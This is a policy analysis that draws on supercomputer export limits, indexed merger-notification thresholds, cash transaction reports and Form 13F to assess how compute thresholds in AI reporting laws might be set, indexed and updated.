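The old level was not blocking much trade either. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Computers at or below the new level of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials acknowledged that the market, and what the administration thought it could control, had determined the new level.

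The State Department conceded that the President's report had gaps but denied that they undermined the decision. It argued that countries could already do most weapons work on uncontrolled computers, if a little more slowly, so a better report would have reached the same conclusion. The department may be right about the outcome, but the repeated omissions still matter to anyone designing a delegation. The law required both market forecasts and a security analysis. The agencies did only the forecasts, which companies supplied without charge, and said they lacked the money and staff for the security analysis.

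### Why changing the number stopped helping

Raising the limit could allow for faster chips, but it could not stop a buyer from linking many permitted computers into a cluster. If the limit were 28,000 MTOPS, for example, a buyer could link three 24,000-MTOPS computers for a theoretical total of 72,000. Actual performance would be lower because the machines spend time dividing up the work and exchanging results. A higher limit would let the buyer build the cluster from more powerful machines, while a limit low enough to prevent clustering would cover ordinary office computers.

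By May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee had reported that computer clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. It estimated that such clusters performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. The software was widely available. GAO's report includes a photograph of a working cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

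Officials disagreed about how much clustering weakened the controls. Clusters were harder to run than to build, and some problems cannot be split into parts for separate machines to solve at the same time. An October 2001 Defense Department study concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone American systems, but other Defense officials thought clustering had made all the controls ineffective. Based on the evidence GAO collected, the controls could still delay a foreign weapons programme and make it more expensive, but they could no longer prevent it from getting the computing power.

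MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single machines. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate (the number of cycles it runs each second) and ignored how quickly the machine moved data to and from memory. Government and industry experts at a December 1997 meeting still considered MTOPS adequate for single processors, but found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They recommended reviewing any such measure every two years. By 2000, the experts GAO consulted called MTOPS outdated and invalid.

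Commerce's advisers looked at other measures, such as the number of processors in a machine or its score on a standard test. Sandia National Laboratory suggested indexing the limit to a multiple of the speed of a chip that had recently entered mass production. This would have kept the number current without a series of presidential reports. One official objected that such a limit would have no basis in national security. The same objection applies to tying a compute threshold to the largest training run. None of the alternatives that Commerce's advisers studied dealt with clustering.

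### A measure written into the statute

The 1997 act let the President change the level but expressed it in MTOPS. In July 2002 Commerce told GAO that it could not replace or eliminate MTOPS unless the statute was changed. The United States had given the same reason in December 2001 for opposing a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 33 countries coordinated export controls on arms and goods with military uses. GAO agreed that the law posed a problem and suggested that the executive branch work with Congress after choosing a new measure.

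Commerce kept using MTOPS for more than three years after that exchange. In December 2003 it raised a separate control level, shared with its Wassenaar partners, from 28,000 MTOPS, according to the *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls.

The Wassenaar countries agreed on a replacement measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific work, and is expressed in weighted teraflops, a unit based on trillions of operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote in January 2006 that the switch might need congressional approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) made the switch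 by regulation that April. The U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* still gives the level in MTOPS and lists no amendment to these sections after October 2000, so the administration evidently changed the measure without changing the statute.

The new formula rated machines in a more modern way, but it still set a speed limit for individual products. Critics of an earlier proposal to count teraflops had said it would replace one measure of relative speed with another, and buyers could still link machines that fell below the limit.

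### How far the precedent applies to training compute

MTOPS measured the speed of a product for sale, so a new generation of chips could push tens of thousands of machines a month past the limit. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, and even Epoch AI's aggressive projection has only a few hundred notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. A compute threshold can therefore go longer without an update before the paperwork becomes excessive, and a 180-day wait would do less harm.

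Clustering does not defeat a training-compute threshold in the same way, either, because the threshold applies to the whole training run, however many chips share the work. Distillation and post-training are a closer parallel, because they can produce capable models that fall below the threshold. Lowering it to cover those models would also cover many ordinary ones, as a lower MTOPS limit would have covered office computers.

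A larger difference between export licensing and AI reporting is their purpose. An export licence is meant to keep a computer away from a foreign buyer, which it can no longer do usefully once the buyer can get the same computing power elsewhere. That was the main reason for raising the MTOPS threshold each time. A reporting duty is meant to tell the government what developers are doing. If a dangerous ability becomes common, the government still needs to know who has it, and may need to require reports from more developers. The fact that the MTOPS threshold only went up is therefore weak support for the AI bills that would allow only increases.

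The 1997 notice rule is closer to an AI reporting law than the licence rule is, because it mainly required companies to submit information. But it could also stop a sale, and a needless objection could lose a company a customer, whereas a needless AI report costs little. It is therefore safer to leave an AI threshold slightly too low while an agency collects evidence for a change. The agency would still have to check the reports it received. The House committee report *Concerns Over High Performance Computer* found inconsistent and incomplete data in some companies' export records where resellers or distributors were listed as the end users.

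An AI reporting law could have almost the same problem with its wording. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that explicit authority to update a compute threshold might not let an agency consider anything except training compute. If training compute stopped tracking what models can do, an agency limited in this way could still adjust the number but would have to ask the legislature for a better measure.

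## Merger notification thresholds: automatic indexing by formula

Merger law has long used a limit that moves by formula, the approach Sandia suggested for supercomputers. Every year since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has adjusted the deal size above which companies must report, and it has no discretion over the result.

### Who must report a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the buyer and the company it is acquiring both file with the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then generally wait 30 days while officials judge whether the deal might harm competition. Officials can demand more documents, which extends the wait, and can ask a federal court to block the deal.

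Since Congress amended the act in 2000, the duty has depended on the value of what the buyer would hold afterwards:

- At $50 million or less, nobody files.
- Between $50 million and $200 million, the companies file if they are large enough themselves. Roughly, one must have sales or assets of at least $100 million and the other at least $10 million.
- Above $200 million, they file whatever their size.

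All of these figures have since risen with the index. As with an AI reporting law, crossing the threshold doesn't imply that a company has done anything wrong. It only brings the deal to officials' attention, although the companies must observe a waiting period before closing it.

### From $15 million to $50 million

The main threshold was $15 million until the 2000 amendments, which the legal news site Mondaq (2001) describes as the first change to the thresholds since 1976. Filings had risen sharply by 2000.

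| Fiscal year | Minimum deal size | Reported transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $15 million | 1,589 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 4,926 |
| 2001 | $50 million from February | 2,376 |
| 2002 | $50 million | 1,187 |
| 2003 | $50 million | 1,014 |
| 2019 | Indexed | 2,089 |
| 2020 | Indexed | 1,637 |

Inflation explains only part of the increase in filings in the 1990s. The total value of reported deals rose from about $222 billion in 1992 to about $3 trillion in 2000, according to the two agencies' annual report for fiscal 2001. The average reported deal therefore grew from about $140 million to about $610 million. A merger boom on that scale would have produced many more filings even if prices had been stable.

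The fall after 2000 also had two causes, the end of the boom and the higher threshold that took effect at the same time. The value of reported deals dropped to about $1 trillion in fiscal 2001.

Second requests, the agencies' demands for more documents, are a better guide to what the higher threshold removed. They fell by 29%, from 98 to 70, while reported transactions fell by 52%. The deals that dropped out were apparently less likely to have worried officials, which suggests that the $15 million threshold had come to cover too many deals. But the figures can't show how many harmful deals below $50 million went ahead unreported. A government that raised a compute threshold would have the same problem, because it would receive reports only from developers above the threshold.

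### The yearly adjustment

Congress also tied the new thresholds to gross national product (GNP), the value of everything that a country's residents and companies produce. The formula for the main threshold is:

threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the year to 30 September 2003)

The indexing method for merger thresholds comes from a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code on people who serve as directors of competing companies. Congress had already ordered that section's thresholds to be "increased (or decreased)" each year with GNP, as determined by the Commerce Department, so a recession can lower the merger threshold too.

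To work out the 2026 figure, start with the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross National Product* (2025). The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, reports GNP each quarter at an annual rate. The four quarters to September 2025 average $30.373 trillion. The FTC's published thresholds imply that GNP in the base year was about $11.345 trillion. The calculation is then:

$50 million × (30.373 ÷ 11.345) = $133.86 million

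The Federal Trade Commission rounds up to the next $100,000, which gives $133.9 million. Its *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) lists this figure, which took effect on 17 February.

The yearly adjustments are small. The first raised the threshold to $53.1 million and the second, in February 2006, raised it to $56.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments*. The latest raised it about 6% from $126.4 million, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). The threshold has risen about 2.7-fold in two decades, while the compute used for frontier language models grows by more than that in a single year, according to Epoch's figures.

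### Why the formula works

The Bureau of Economic Analysis measures GNP for many other purposes, and no company planning a merger can noticeably change it. The FTC only has to calculate the new thresholds from it. When the FTC set up the yearly procedure in *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005), it skipped notice and comment because it considered the changes technical. It publishes the new figures each January, and they take effect 30 days later. By contrast, each increase in the MTOPS notice level required a presidential report and a wait of 60 to 180 days.

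Congress kept questions of judgement separate from the indexing formula. The FTC may define terms and exempt kinds of deals that are unlikely to break the antitrust laws, but only through ordinary rulemaking and with the agreement of the head of the Antitrust Division.

The formula also addresses a fairly simple problem. A dollar threshold goes out of date mainly because inflation pushes ordinary deals over it without making them more important. The formula uses GNP in current dollars, which rises with real economic growth as well as prices, so it slightly overcorrects for inflation and keeps the minimum deal at about the same size relative to the economy. Congress indexed the filing fees to consumer prices instead, in an appropriations act for 2023.

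Indexing doesn't keep the number of filings steady. Filings fell from 2,089 in fiscal 2019 to 1,637 in fiscal 2020, and the financial news service Reorg (2021) reports that they then surged in 2021. Each adjustment alone has little effect. FTC staff estimated in 2005 that a typical year's adjustment would have exempted 45 deals from notification in fiscal 2003, about 4% of the total.

Two details of the scheme would matter for an AI law. First, Congress indexed only the figures in the act, while the FTC's own rules contained others, including a $50 million limit for some foreign acquisitions. The FTC chose to adjust those too, adding "(as adjusted)" after each figure so that one table published each January updates them all. The drafters of the supercomputer law had missed the need to update related figures together when they left the level for post-delivery checks unchanged. Second, indexing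 to GNP would suit the $500 million revenue figure in California's AI law as well as it suits merger thresholds, whatever happens to the compute figure.

In a merger, a buyer who files under one year's threshold has a year to reach it, even if the FTC raises it in the meantime. A developer can likewise start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another, so an indexed compute threshold would need a rule on which one applies.

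### Three possible indexes for compute

An indexed compute threshold would need a statistic that does for training runs what GNP does for mergers. Three quantities are plausible candidates.

| Candidate | Who measures it | Can firms influence it? | Drift it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | Developers, with outside estimates | Yes, through one very large run or by secrecy | More models above the line |
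| Hardware price-performance | Chip makers and buyers | Yes, especially the main chip maker | Cheaper chips |
| Market cost of a run | Price trackers or an agency | Yes, especially large cloud companies | Cheaper chips and changes in rental prices |

The size of the largest training run is often secret, and one company can change it. A law could require developers to report their largest runs, but they would then supply the number that determines their own duties. By contrast, GNP adds up the output of an entire economy, so a mistake about one company hardly affects the total.

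Hardware price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, depends on how one counts operations. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. If an index switched from the 16-bit to the 8-bit figure as developers did, it would double without any new chip. In practice, Meta achieved only about 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per second per H100 when it trained the largest version of Llama 3.

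An agency could reduce the confusion by basing the index on one type of arithmetic and one class of chip. It would then have to revise those choices as chips changed, much as Commerce had to reconsider MTOPS, so the index would no longer update by formula alone.

The market cost of a run is the most practical of the three, because developers rent chips by the hour and cloud companies advertise their prices. In a survey of 285 H100 listings from 48 providers, the median price was $3.38 an hour in August 2026, about 12% higher than a year earlier. But the lowest prices were around $1.50, and some of the largest cloud companies, including Google, which also develops frontier models, charged more than $12. Large customers negotiate private discounts, and developers who own their chips pay no rent. Somebody would have to decide which price represents the market.

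### What 10^26 operations cost

The choice of price makes a large difference. Suppose that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, in the middle of Meta's range:

1. In an hour, one chip performs 400 trillion × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations.
2. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours.
3. At $3 per chip-hour, the run costs about $208 million. At $1.50, it costs about $104 million.

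The same reasoning in reverse gives the number of operations that a fixed budget buys:

operations = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × useful operations per second

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $104 million | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $7.50 | $521 million | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The price in the last row is close to the lowest H100 price at Amazon's cloud service. All three prices were available in mid-2026, so a threshold of $100 million could correspond to anything from about 2 × 10^25 to nearly 10^26 operations. For example, Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train. On these assumptions, a model of that size would cost $133 million at $3 per chip-hour, which is above the threshold, but $67 million at $1.50, which is below it.

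An error of 1% in GNP would move the merger threshold by about 1%, but a compute threshold based on chip prices changes fivefold depending on which actual price is used for the same chip.

The calculation also assumes that every developer uses its chips equally well. A cost test counts hours when chips sit idle or wait for data, so a developer who wastes computing power reaches $100 million with fewer useful operations than an efficient one. This is a drawback in a law about dangerous abilities, because the efficient developer probably builds the better model.

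### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, relies on market cost, as California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act did in part. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. By late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

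The sponsor's 13 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has one coverage test for AI systems and another for companies. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States", as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines. A company is covered if it operates such a system, alone or as part of another product, offers it to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

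Because the bill uses a market price, a developer can't escape the law by owning its chips or negotiating a cheap contract. But the bill leaves the Secretary to decide which chips and contracts count as the market, and it doesn't specify which date's price to use. If the Secretary applied current prices to old runs, a model that cost $150 million to train would fall below the threshold once prices halved. Using the price at the time of training would keep it covered.

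The word "develop" may also include experiments and later rounds of training, which a count of the main training run would leave out.

The bill would also give the Secretary discretion that goes well beyond finding a price. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after, the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, the abilities of the covered systems, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It sets no range for the new figure. The Secretary could raise or lower the $100 million, and could probably replace the cost test with a different one.

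This is a broad delegation that includes a price index. The power to rewrite the definitions would let the Secretary bring in a cheap but dangerous system that no price formula would catch. But developers could not rely on the definition for more than about a year, under a law with penalties of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The department would also struggle to finish an ordinary rulemaking every year.

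### Why a cost threshold misses efficient models

If Congress left the $100 million figure alone and the Secretary updated only the price of compute, the threshold in operations would still rise, because the same sum buys more operations as chips improve. This would keep smaller developers out of the law, which is useful if the aim is to cover only companies with very large budgets. But it would also exempt models that are as dangerous as those the law used to cover.

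Better training methods make this worse. Suppose that the cost of an operation halves every two years and that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the central estimate for pre-training used earlier. At $3 per chip-hour, $100 million today pays for a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Four years later:

- The same ability needs 81 times fewer operations, about 5.9 × 10^23.
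- Each operation costs a quarter as much, so training the model costs about $310,000.
- The $100 million threshold corresponds to about 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

A later model with the same abilities as one just at the cost threshold today would be 324 times below that threshold, but 81 times below a threshold fixed at 4.8 × 10^25 operations. A cost threshold therefore stops covering models with dangerous abilities sooner than a fixed number of operations does.

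Rental prices can rise, as H100 prices did up to August 2026. If the price of a chip-hour rises and the chip's useful speed stays the same, $100 million buys fewer operations, so the threshold covers smaller training runs. But a newer chip may cost more per hour and less per operation, so an index based only on the H100 would become misleading as developers switched to newer chips.

To keep covering models with the same abilities, an index would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. The obvious measure to index to is algorithmic efficiency, but Ho's 80% range for its yearly gain runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 5 × 10^25 at the low end of that range and 2 × 10^24 at the high end, so whoever chose the estimate would effectively set the threshold.

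## Cash transaction reports and Form 13F: reporting thresholds left in place for decades

Congress indexed its merger thresholds in 2000, but two other financial reporting thresholds have not changed since the 1970s. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and investment managers with more than $100 million in shares must disclose their holdings. Because prices have risen and the stock market has grown much larger, these thresholds now bring in far more reports than they did at first. Neither requirement stops anyone from doing business, so both are a good test of the claim that a threshold can safely cover too much if it triggers only a report.

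### The $10,000 cash report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires the Treasury to collect reports that are highly useful to investigators, but it doesn't set a dollar threshold for reporting cash transactions. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a regulation it completed in 1972, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A bank, casino or money transmitter must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in one day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and police and prosecutors can search them.

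The $10,000 threshold set in 1972 would be about $72,880 in 2023 prices. The American Bankers Association's *Letter to FinCEN on CTR PRA* (2024) traces the $10,000 figure back 80 years and puts it at nearly $170,000 today. Institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002, more than 15 million in 2006, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008), and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. Part of the increase came from bank software that is better than a human teller at spotting small transactions that add up to $10,000. But GAO calculates that filings would have been at least 90% lower in every year since 2014 if the threshold had kept up with consumer prices.

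The Treasury never needed a new law to raise the cash reporting threshold. FinCEN can raise it under its existing authority, as America's Credit Unions (2024) pointed out when it asked for a threshold of $30,000. FinCEN studied an increase in 2004 and asked users of the reports about raising the threshold in 2019, but changed nothing either time. Congress then ordered the Treasury to review the threshold, consider tying it to inflation and report back by January 2022. The Treasury had still not done so in July 2024, and officials blamed competing priorities.

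The agency had full power over the threshold for half a century, and eventually a statutory deadline for reviewing it, but left the amount unchanged. This counts against the expectation that delegation will keep a threshold current.

### What the reports cost and who uses them

FinCEN estimates that a report takes about eight minutes, which GAO converts to a cost of $3.40. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed thought the official estimates were reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81 per report. One said the branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes. At $3.40 to $81 each, 20.9 million reports would cost between $71 million and $1.7 billion a year.

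By the end of fiscal 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million cash transaction reports that institutions had filed since the start of fiscal 2014. Filers therefore spent about $63 per opened report by FinCEN's estimate of filing costs, and $1,500 by the highest estimate. The cost per useful report is uncertain because some agencies also read reports on their own systems, and investigators can see a summary in the portal without opening the report. They can also download thousands of reports at once without reading them.

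Investigators still want the reports. GAO surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% responded. It estimates that 91% of agencies consider the reports important to their cases and 76% think a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. The reports may also be useful even when nobody reads them, because some criminals split up their deposits to stay below $10,000. Doing this is itself a crime, and banks must report customers they suspect of it. Banks reported more than 900,000 suspected cases in each year from 2019 to 2023. However, an estimated 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently from banks' reports of suspicious activity.

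The size of a transaction is a poor guide to whether its report will be useful. In fiscal 2023 agencies opened 3.4% of the reports on amounts above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller amounts. The type of business that filed the report mattered more. Agencies opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, but less than 3% of those from banks. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut filings by 65% in 2023, but some of the lost reports would have been useful.

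GAO therefore recommended that FinCEN use its data on which reports agencies open to decide which reports to stop requiring, either by raising the threshold or by exempting more customers. Congress called for exemptions in 1994, but large banks told GAO that they rarely use them because documenting that a customer qualifies costs more than filing the report. If an AI law let developers of harmless models apply for an exemption, it could go largely unused for the same reason.

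### Proposals and changes in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN has recently used a much lower threshold for some money services businesses near the border with Mexico. These businesses had to report cash transactions above $200 until a new order raised the figure to $1,000 in September 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. A later order kept the $1,000 figure from 7 March to 2 September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*. An agency can evidently change a threshold quickly for a small group and a limited time, even when it leaves the national one unchanged.

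The national threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026. The American Bankers Association wants at least $30,000, and Anthony, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the Treasury to raise every Bank Secrecy Act threshold in line with inflation. FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, with comments open until 9 June, but did not propose a higher threshold. Roland (2026) reports that members of Congress then urged FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the threshold, and she replied that senior Treasury officials might take steps to do so.

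### Form 13F and a power to lower the threshold

Congress wrote the other threshold into a 1975 statute that requires large investment managers to report the American shares they control. Congress wanted regulators and the public to see how big institutions affect the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects the reports every quarter on Form 13F and publishes them.

Section 13(f)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act applies to managers with holdings "of at least $100,000,000 or such lesser amount" as the SEC sets by rule, though the SEC may not go below $10 million. Congress apparently expected any later change to extend coverage to smaller managers, and the SEC promised the Senate it would consider their costs before lowering the threshold.

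The Form 13F threshold would have covered about 300 managers in 1975, with roughly 75% of all institutional shareholdings by value. By the end of 2018 it covered 5,089. The SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (July 2020) proposed raising it to $3.5 billion, which would have been the first change in 45 years.

The clause that lets the SEC choose a "lesser amount" does not let it choose a greater one. The SEC relied instead on section 13(f)(3), which lets it exempt any manager or class of managers, and on a 1975 Senate report that said the SEC would "have authority to raise or lower" the threshold. A court might have accepted this argument, but exempting nine filers in ten is close to rewriting the definition, and the Senate report was not part of the act. An AI statute that lets an agency move its threshold in only one direction, as the FRONTIER Act would, could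 likewise leave the agency without clear authority if it later needs to move the threshold in the other direction.

The SEC chose $3.5 billion because the American stock market had grown nearly 36-fold since 1975. It also considered consumer prices and the returns an investor would have earned on shares.

| Threshold | What it reflects | Managers still reporting | Reported value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
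| $100 million | The 1975 figure | 5,089 | 100% |
| $400 million | One index of consumer prices | 2,188 | 98.1% |
| $500 million | Another index of consumer prices | 1,904 | 97.6% |
| $3.5 billion | Growth of the stock market | 550 | 90.8% |
| $9.5 billion | Returns on shares | about 300 | about 85% |

Before rounding, the highest of these figures is 26 times the lowest, although all of them update the same $100 million over almost the same years. The SEC made its choice because Congress had wanted to cover managers who were large relative to the market. But a threshold of $400 million would have exempted more than half of the filers and lost less than 2% of the reported value. Raising it further to $3.5 billion would have exempted 1,638 more managers and lost another 7.3%.

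The SEC's 2020 proposal to raise the Form 13F threshold would have ended reporting for 4,539 managers, or 89.2% of filers, with shares worth about $2.3 trillion. K&L Gates' *SEC Proposes Amendments to Form 13F, Proposes Increasing 13F Reporting Threshold* (2020) noted that sponsors of some investment funds rely on the form to identify their own shareholders and would have less information. The SEC listed academics, journalists, lawyers and other investors among the users, and acknowledged that some uses had developed because so many managers had to file. The extra reports had become valuable to people Congress did not have in mind in 1975, who got them for free.

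In *SEC Proposes Amendments to Increase Form 13F Reporting Threshold* (2020), Sidley expected a final rule no earlier than the end of 2020 and thought the timing could depend on that year's election. The SEC did not adopt the increase. In the proposal, the SEC had also promised that its staff would review the threshold every five years, according to Olshan's *SEC Proposes Increase in Form 13F Reporting Threshold and Other Changes* (2020).

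### The argument for tolerating extra reports

Both systems have kept working although prices and the stock market have long outgrown their thresholds. That suggests an argument for leaving a fixed compute threshold alone, provided that it triggers only a report:

1. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that don't need watching.
2. Each of these costs its developer some time to report and costs officials some time to read about.
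3. If the threshold is too high instead, the government may know nothing about a dangerous model.
4. The second mistake can be far more expensive, and officials may not notice it until something goes wrong.
5. A legislature should therefore accept a threshold that covers too much, as long as the cost in step 2 stays small.

The yearly cost of over-inclusion is:

cost = extra models × (cost of reporting on a model + cost of reading the report)

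In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations or own a very large computing cluster. The bureau estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year. The proposal never became a final rule.

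The bureau gave no cost in dollars, so the table assumes that a developer's staff or lawyers cost $200 an hour. It also assumes that officials spend a week on each quarterly report, or 160 hours per model a year, at $100 an hour. The two columns of totals are for 30 and 200 models, close to Epoch AI's median projections for the start of 2027 and for 2030. The totals count each model as a separate respondent, which overstates the cost if a few companies train most of the models.

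| Yearly burden | 30 models | 200 models | The extra 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' hours | 10,000 | 66,667 | 56,667 |
| Developers' cost | $2.0 million | $13.3 million | $11.3 million |
| Officials' hours | 4,800 | 32,000 | 27,200 |
| Officials' cost | $0.5 million | $3.2 million | $2.7 million |
| Total cost | $2.5 million | $16.5 million | about $14 million |

If only the first 30 models are worth watching, requiring reports on the rest costs about $14 million a year. A developer would spend about $67,000 on reporting for each model, or 0.03% of the $208 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at $3 per chip-hour.

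Official estimates of paperwork can be much too low. The highest estimate that banks gave GAO was 24 times FinCEN's. If the bureau's estimate is too low by the same factor, the 170 extra models would cost their developers about $270 million a year. That is a substantial sum, but at $1.6 million per model it is less than 1% of the cost of training. The burden would be heavier for an open-source project that earns little from its model. Omaar (2024) made a similar objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and added that a compute threshold may miss high-performing models.

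The extra reports' cost of $14 million a year is small, but it is worthwhile only if they prevent at least that much damage on average. California's SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. To justify their cost, the reports would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1.4 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from reports on models that seem harmless. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.014 points would be enough. The argument is strongest for people who think that AI could cause damage on that larger scale and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which models are harmless.

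### Heavier duties on an old definition

This calculation holds only while the reporting duty stays light, and the duty to report cash transactions grew heavier. The threshold never changed, but Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to more kinds of business. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together a customer's transactions during the day, including those at different branches. The form now has 57 fields, and an estimated 60% of the agencies with access to the reports rarely or never use the gender field.

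Something similar could happen to a statutory definition of frontier models. Later drafters can attach audits, licences or larger penalties to it without asking whether it still covers the right models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, but a future legislature could reverse both decisions.

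If a yearly audit cost $500,000 per model, auditing the extra 170 models would add $85 million a year, six times the cost of reporting on them. A licensing requirement could cost far more by delaying a product. The risk that new duties will be tied to the old threshold seems the most serious objection to leaving it alone. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring every new duty to have its own threshold, though it couldn't force later legislatures to comply.

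### Reports that give away secrets

Besides taking hours of work, filing Form 13F reveals a manager's holdings to competitors, who can copy its investments or trade ahead of it. The SEC estimated the direct cost of filing at $15,000 to $30,000 a year for the smaller managers, but could not estimate the indirect cost of disclosure. One study it cited found that hedge funds performed worse after they began filing, possibly because they had revealed trade secrets. Managers below $3.5 billion submitted about three-quarters of all requests to keep holdings confidential, although they held only 9.2% of the reported value.

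AI developers would have more to lose from a leak. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to keep companies' answers confidential and called the information "extremely sensitive", since it included how they protect their models from theft and what dangerous abilities they had found. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and keeps the more sensitive reports to the state out of public records. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal those reports.

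Keeping reports confidential solves most of the problem that Form 13F creates, but the reports can still be stolen. Adding 170 models to a government database makes it a more attractive target and exposes more companies to a single breach. The agency can limit this risk by asking for less information about models it has no particular reason to worry about.

### Too many reports to read

Excess reports can also hide the important ones. Institutions had filed nearly 50 million cash reports by April 1993, and GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) found that the volume had made analysis "difficult, expensive, and time-consuming". Thirty years later the problem is less severe, because investigators mostly search the database for the name of someone they already suspect, and a report on an innocent restaurant hardly hinders that search.

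Officials can't use AI reports that way, because they would be looking for signs of danger in long technical documents, without a suspect's name to search for. In the example above, the reports on 30 models take 4,800 hours a year to read, the work of about three people. If the number of models rose to 200 and the agency hired nobody, officials would have 24 hours a year for each model instead of 160.

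That loss of attention could matter more than the $14 million. It is also easier to prevent here than with cash reports, since 200 models are few enough for officials to skim every report and study the ones that stand out. Reading all 200 properly would take about 18 officials. An agency that can't afford them could sort the reports by safety test results, much as GAO wanted FinCEN to find out which cash reports investigators use.

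### A light duty by compute and heavier duties by revenue

A law can reduce all of these costs by asking for a short report from every developer above the compute threshold and more from those with large revenues, as California does. Suppose that 60 of the 200 models belong to companies above the revenue line. The other 140 need a short report that takes 40 hours a year to write and a day to read:

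- Developers spend 25,600 hours instead of 66,667.
- Officials spend 10,720 hours instead of 32,000.
- The total cost falls from $16.5 million to about $6.2 million a year.

The saving is larger if the legislature later adds a more expensive duty. Audits at $500,000 each would cost $30 million for the 60 models, instead of $100 million for all 200. The compute threshold could then stay too low for years without doing much harm, because the expensive duties would no longer depend on it alone.

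This design is weak because revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. The three trade groups objected to SB 53 for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They also cited the expert group that advised California's governor, which had warned that thresholds based on a company's size may miss such developers and cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI. Under a two-level law, a small company with the most dangerous model of the year would file only the short report. That report would need to include the results of any tests for dangerous abilities, which California's short report does not require.

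## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 that the Commission can amend

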